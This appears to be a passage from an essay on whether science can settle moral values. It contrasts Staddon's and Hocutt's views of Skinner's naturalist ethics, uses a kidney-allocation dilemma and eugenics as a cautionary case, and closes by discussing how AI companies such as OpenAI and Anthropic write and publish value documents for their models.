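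John Staddon, a psychologist at Duke University, thinks that scientists often miss the extra premise because their own values seem obvious to them. In *Faith, Fact, and Behaviorism*, he notes that Skinner once dismissed "quibbling about the word improve" as unhelpful. Staddon uses eugenics as a warning. It is a fact that selective breeding works on people as it does on dogs, but it was an article of faith that the human race needed improving and that experts knew how to do it. Staddon quotes a list of supporters that includes Theodore Roosevelt, Alexander Graham Bell and the National Academy of Sciences. North Carolina's Eugenics Board, which oversaw forced sterilizations, operated until 1977. Many supporters of eugenics no doubt thought they were as altruistic and disinterested as the engineers in Hocutt's summary.

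Skinner traced what people find good or bad to the survival of the species, but Staddon argues that survival is a poor guide. Nobody can reliably predict which beliefs will help a civilization last, and many people would reject some that might, such as the belief that women should be confined to childbearing.

### The naturalist's reply

Naturalists can reply that evidence often settles disputes that sound purely moral. If the kidney were certain to fail in the older patient within a month, few people would still want the coin toss. If favoring the young led older people to stop registering as donors, the rule might reduce the total years of life saved. A science of values could discover many such facts, and hospitals would be foolish to ignore them.

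Religion doesn't avoid the gap either. Even if God has commanded something, one still needs the premise that people ought to obey God. Georges could fairly say that religious and secular people both have to start from some value, but that secular people at least let evidence correct the rest.

For Hocutt, that starting point is what people care about. In *Naturalist Moral Theory*, Hocutt (2009) defended Skinner and the biologist E. O. Wilson, saying that the supposed fallacies in their ethics were important contributions to a naturalistic understanding of moral choice. Staddon (2009) answered in *Faith and Goodness* that Hocutt's position amounts to "you should do what you want to do". A naturalist might respond that nobody has an objective test for which desires are worthy, so calling a desire unworthy only expresses another desire.

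That response is hard to refute, but it doesn't settle who should get the kidney. Both patients want it, and both need it to live. If the hospital polled the public and found that 70% preferred the coin toss, it would still need a reason to let the majority decide. Hocutt's approach explains where values come from better than it settles conflicts between people. Georges's new science would have the same limitation, and someone outside the laboratory would have to choose the rule for deciding such cases.

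### Who writes the values down now?

AI companies already make choices of this kind. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These documents describe how the models should behave, and the companies use them in training. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on its models, which generally outrank users' instructions.

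The companies did not derive their values from a science. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the results. This is close to the informed public choice that Evans and Coast to Coast AM associate with Georges, but Anthropic's staff still had to turn the votes into a document and decide how to use it.

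In most cases, then, employees of private companies write the rules, which is closer to Hocutt's picture than to Evans's. These employees are not free of egos or interests, since their employers compete for customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to publish their rules, so other people can criticize them. Courts and legislatures can also restrain the companies. A user who dislikes a model's values can complain or switch to a competitor's model, but has no vote on the next version of the rules.
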